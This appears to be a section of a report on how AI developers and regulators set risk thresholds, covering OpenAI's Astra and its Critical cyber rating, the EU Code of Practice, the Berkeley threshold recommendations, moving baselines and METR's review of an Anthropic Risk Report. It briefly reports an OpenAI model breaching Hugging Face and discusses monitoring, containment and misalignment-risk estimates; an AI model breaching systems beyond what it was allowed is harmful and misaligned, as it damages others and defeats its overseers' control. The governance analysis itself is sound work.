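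Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over competitors and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained. In most other situations, the company decides whether to pause. In November 2026, it used that discretion to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

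### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example of how a threshold works in practice. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff first choose a score for each automated test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They then run the tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as work with outside experts. The group considers all the evidence, so its decision still depends partly on expert judgement.

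On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It based this on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

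Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A critic had noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the response to Critical abilities was still missing. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

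The threshold therefore had some effect, because a company doesn't accept that much overhead without a reason. But OpenAI was rewriting its rules while it had a model to be assessed under them, which gives a company a reason to choose rules that the model can pass. The Astra case is a good reason to specify safeguards at least one level ahead.

### Risk identification under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to help show they comply. Developers that choose another method must still meet the Act's requirements, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

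The Code's chapter on safety and security combines a fixed list with an open search. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

OpenAI voiced support for the Code three months after it stopped tracking persuasion. Following the Code would require it to assess manipulation regardless of its own criteria. In May 2026, it published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026).

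For the open search, a signatory lists other possible risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the sources for this list include incident reports, data collected after release and guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Besides a model's capabilities, signatories must consider its tendencies, such as inventing facts, and the conditions of its use, such as how closely people supervise it.

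Developers then write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Each scenario describes a source, event and consequence, as in the workshop, but on a larger scale. One scenario could describe many employers using the same model and all marking down applicants for the same career breaks, a pattern that no single employer's register shows. The Code encourages developers to collect feedback from users, but the rejected applicants in this scenario aren't users of the model.

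After analysing the risks, each signatory compares them with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests are faulty or people get around its safeguards. Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. As CSET argues, this prevents it from relaxing its limits just before a release.

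### Forecasting the next tier

Signatories must also estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. They have to justify the dates and state their assumptions, and can use forecasting methods, expert surveys or other professional estimates. For example, a company could run a small Delphi panel of its own researchers before each major training run. If the panel's median estimate is eight months and the new safeguards would take a year to build, the company has to start building them now or plan to delay.

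The AI Office receives the frameworks unredacted, so it could combine the forecasts. An average would be the wrong summary, because the danger begins when the first company gets there. Suppose three companies each see a 30% chance of reaching a dangerous level within a year. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them gets there would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^3 \approx 66\%$$

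The companies use similar chips and methods, so their progress probably isn't independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one succeeds would be only 30%. A regulator would need to ask what each forecast depends on to know where the chance lies between 30% and 66%.

The companies also define their own tiers, so one might forecast when its model will be able to "help a novice make a known weapon", while another forecasts when its model will pass a particular laboratory test. To combine these forecasts, the AI Office would first have to ask every company about the same event, as the organiser of a Delphi study does.

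### How experts shaped the Berkeley thresholds

Outside experts have also tried to help set the limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. A group of 27 countries and the EU announced that they would do the same. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) set out to advise both groups in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

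The researchers held a roundtable at the University of California, Berkeley, where they work, on 12 November 2024 and published a first draft the same month. They held an online workshop on 16 December and collected further comments by email. The participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government, and the final paper names more than 30 of them.

The draft defined intolerable risks mainly by what malicious people could do with a model's abilities. Participants raised harms that build up as organisations adopt AI for important decisions, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. Their feedback changed the scope, and the final paper covers eight categories, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Biased hiring could therefore count as an intolerable risk if it harmed enough people, though it would not meet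 OpenAI's criteria.

Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, comparing each model with a suitable base case and involving many kinds of stakeholder. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to exact ones later, and leave the final red lines to governments and companies. The participants don't necessarily endorse these recommendations. The exercise is stronger evidence that consultation can add to a list of risks than that experts agree on where to set thresholds.

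### Ability and harm

Raman and colleagues call a model's capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Suppose one model falls just short of a weapons-capability threshold and is available to 100 million people with weak safeguards, while another is just over the threshold and is available only to 200 vetted scientists. The first could easily be more dangerous, but only the second triggers extra measures. Capability thresholds also don't cover harm that comes from what a model does badly, such as marking down job applicants for career breaks.

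A fixed list can also discourage people from looking for other risks. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it, but a company has less reason to build a test for a risk it doesn't track. The Research Categories partly solve this problem. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic instead supports its assessment of misalignment partly by claiming that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which critics can at least dispute. Companies could go further and publish the risks they considered and rejected, with the reason for each, as OpenAI did for persuasion.

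The argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test a model and act on the result before anyone is harmed. Thresholds based on the probability of harm would be closer to what people care about, but they are harder to apply than limits on test results. Raman and colleagues warn that probability estimates for rare events may give only a very broad range.

However, the tests are often least clear close to the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research had become harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. TuttoTech describes the same difficulty in biology, where the available tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one. A sensible compromise is to use rough risk estimates to set thresholds and tests to decide when to act. When the tests are inconclusive, the company should assume that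 the model has crossed the threshold, much as OpenAI did when it spoke publicly about Astra before it was sure.

### Baselines that move

Whether a model adds risk depends on what people could do without it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each compare their models with a fixed baseline for at least some thresholds. OpenAI's baseline for help with biological weapons is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's baseline for misuse is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best models of 2023.

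When developers decide on safeguards, they can use a baseline that changes as other companies release models. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

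Each of these decisions can be reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can already download an equivalent. But small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack starts at 1%, and each of ten successive releases raises it by a fifth compared with the models already available. Every developer can describe its own contribution as small, yet the chance ends up at about 6.2% (1% × 1.2¹⁰). Some observers quoted by TuttoTech fear that risk will rise gradually like this without any single event causing alarm.

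Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

The EU Code also contains moving baselines. Its security commitment doesn't apply to models that are less capable than one anyone can download, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows. This exemption makes sense for a single model, but no model report gives the total risk from all models combined. The AI Office is better placed to estimate that total because it receives reports from many companies.

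### Outside checks on developers' judgements

Developers have a commercial interest in finding their own risks acceptable, so outsiders need to check their reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and had supported this partly with a survey of how people inside the company used them.

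METR found the evidence from Anthropic's survey inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if none of 20 randomly chosen researchers thought a model could replace them, the true share of researchers who thought so could still be about 14%. METR also objected to the survey's framing and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

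METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's report did not justify the conclusion, and METR's review came too late to affect the release. METR planned for changes to the report, but in its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* it still considered the conclusion poorly supported.

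A review can only catch mistakes in the part it covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's next report, describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. METR's May review covered automated research, not those filters. In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

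Companies still control much of this access. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The trust approves the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. METR has also tried comparing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Signatories to the EU Code must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith.

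Incidents provide a check that doesn't depend on forecasts. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that one of its models breaching Hugging Face had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. But a company can only report incidents it notices, and a gap in a filter may leave no victim to complain.

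Staff may notice such problems first. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect those who report, and provides a way to report without going through the officer in charge of the policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The EU Code asks signatories not to retaliate against staff who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities.

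These protections are most useful to people who can see the evidence. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while OpenAI lets staff request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. An engineer who sees only a summary might learn that the group judged a model to be below a threshold, but not that two members disagreed.
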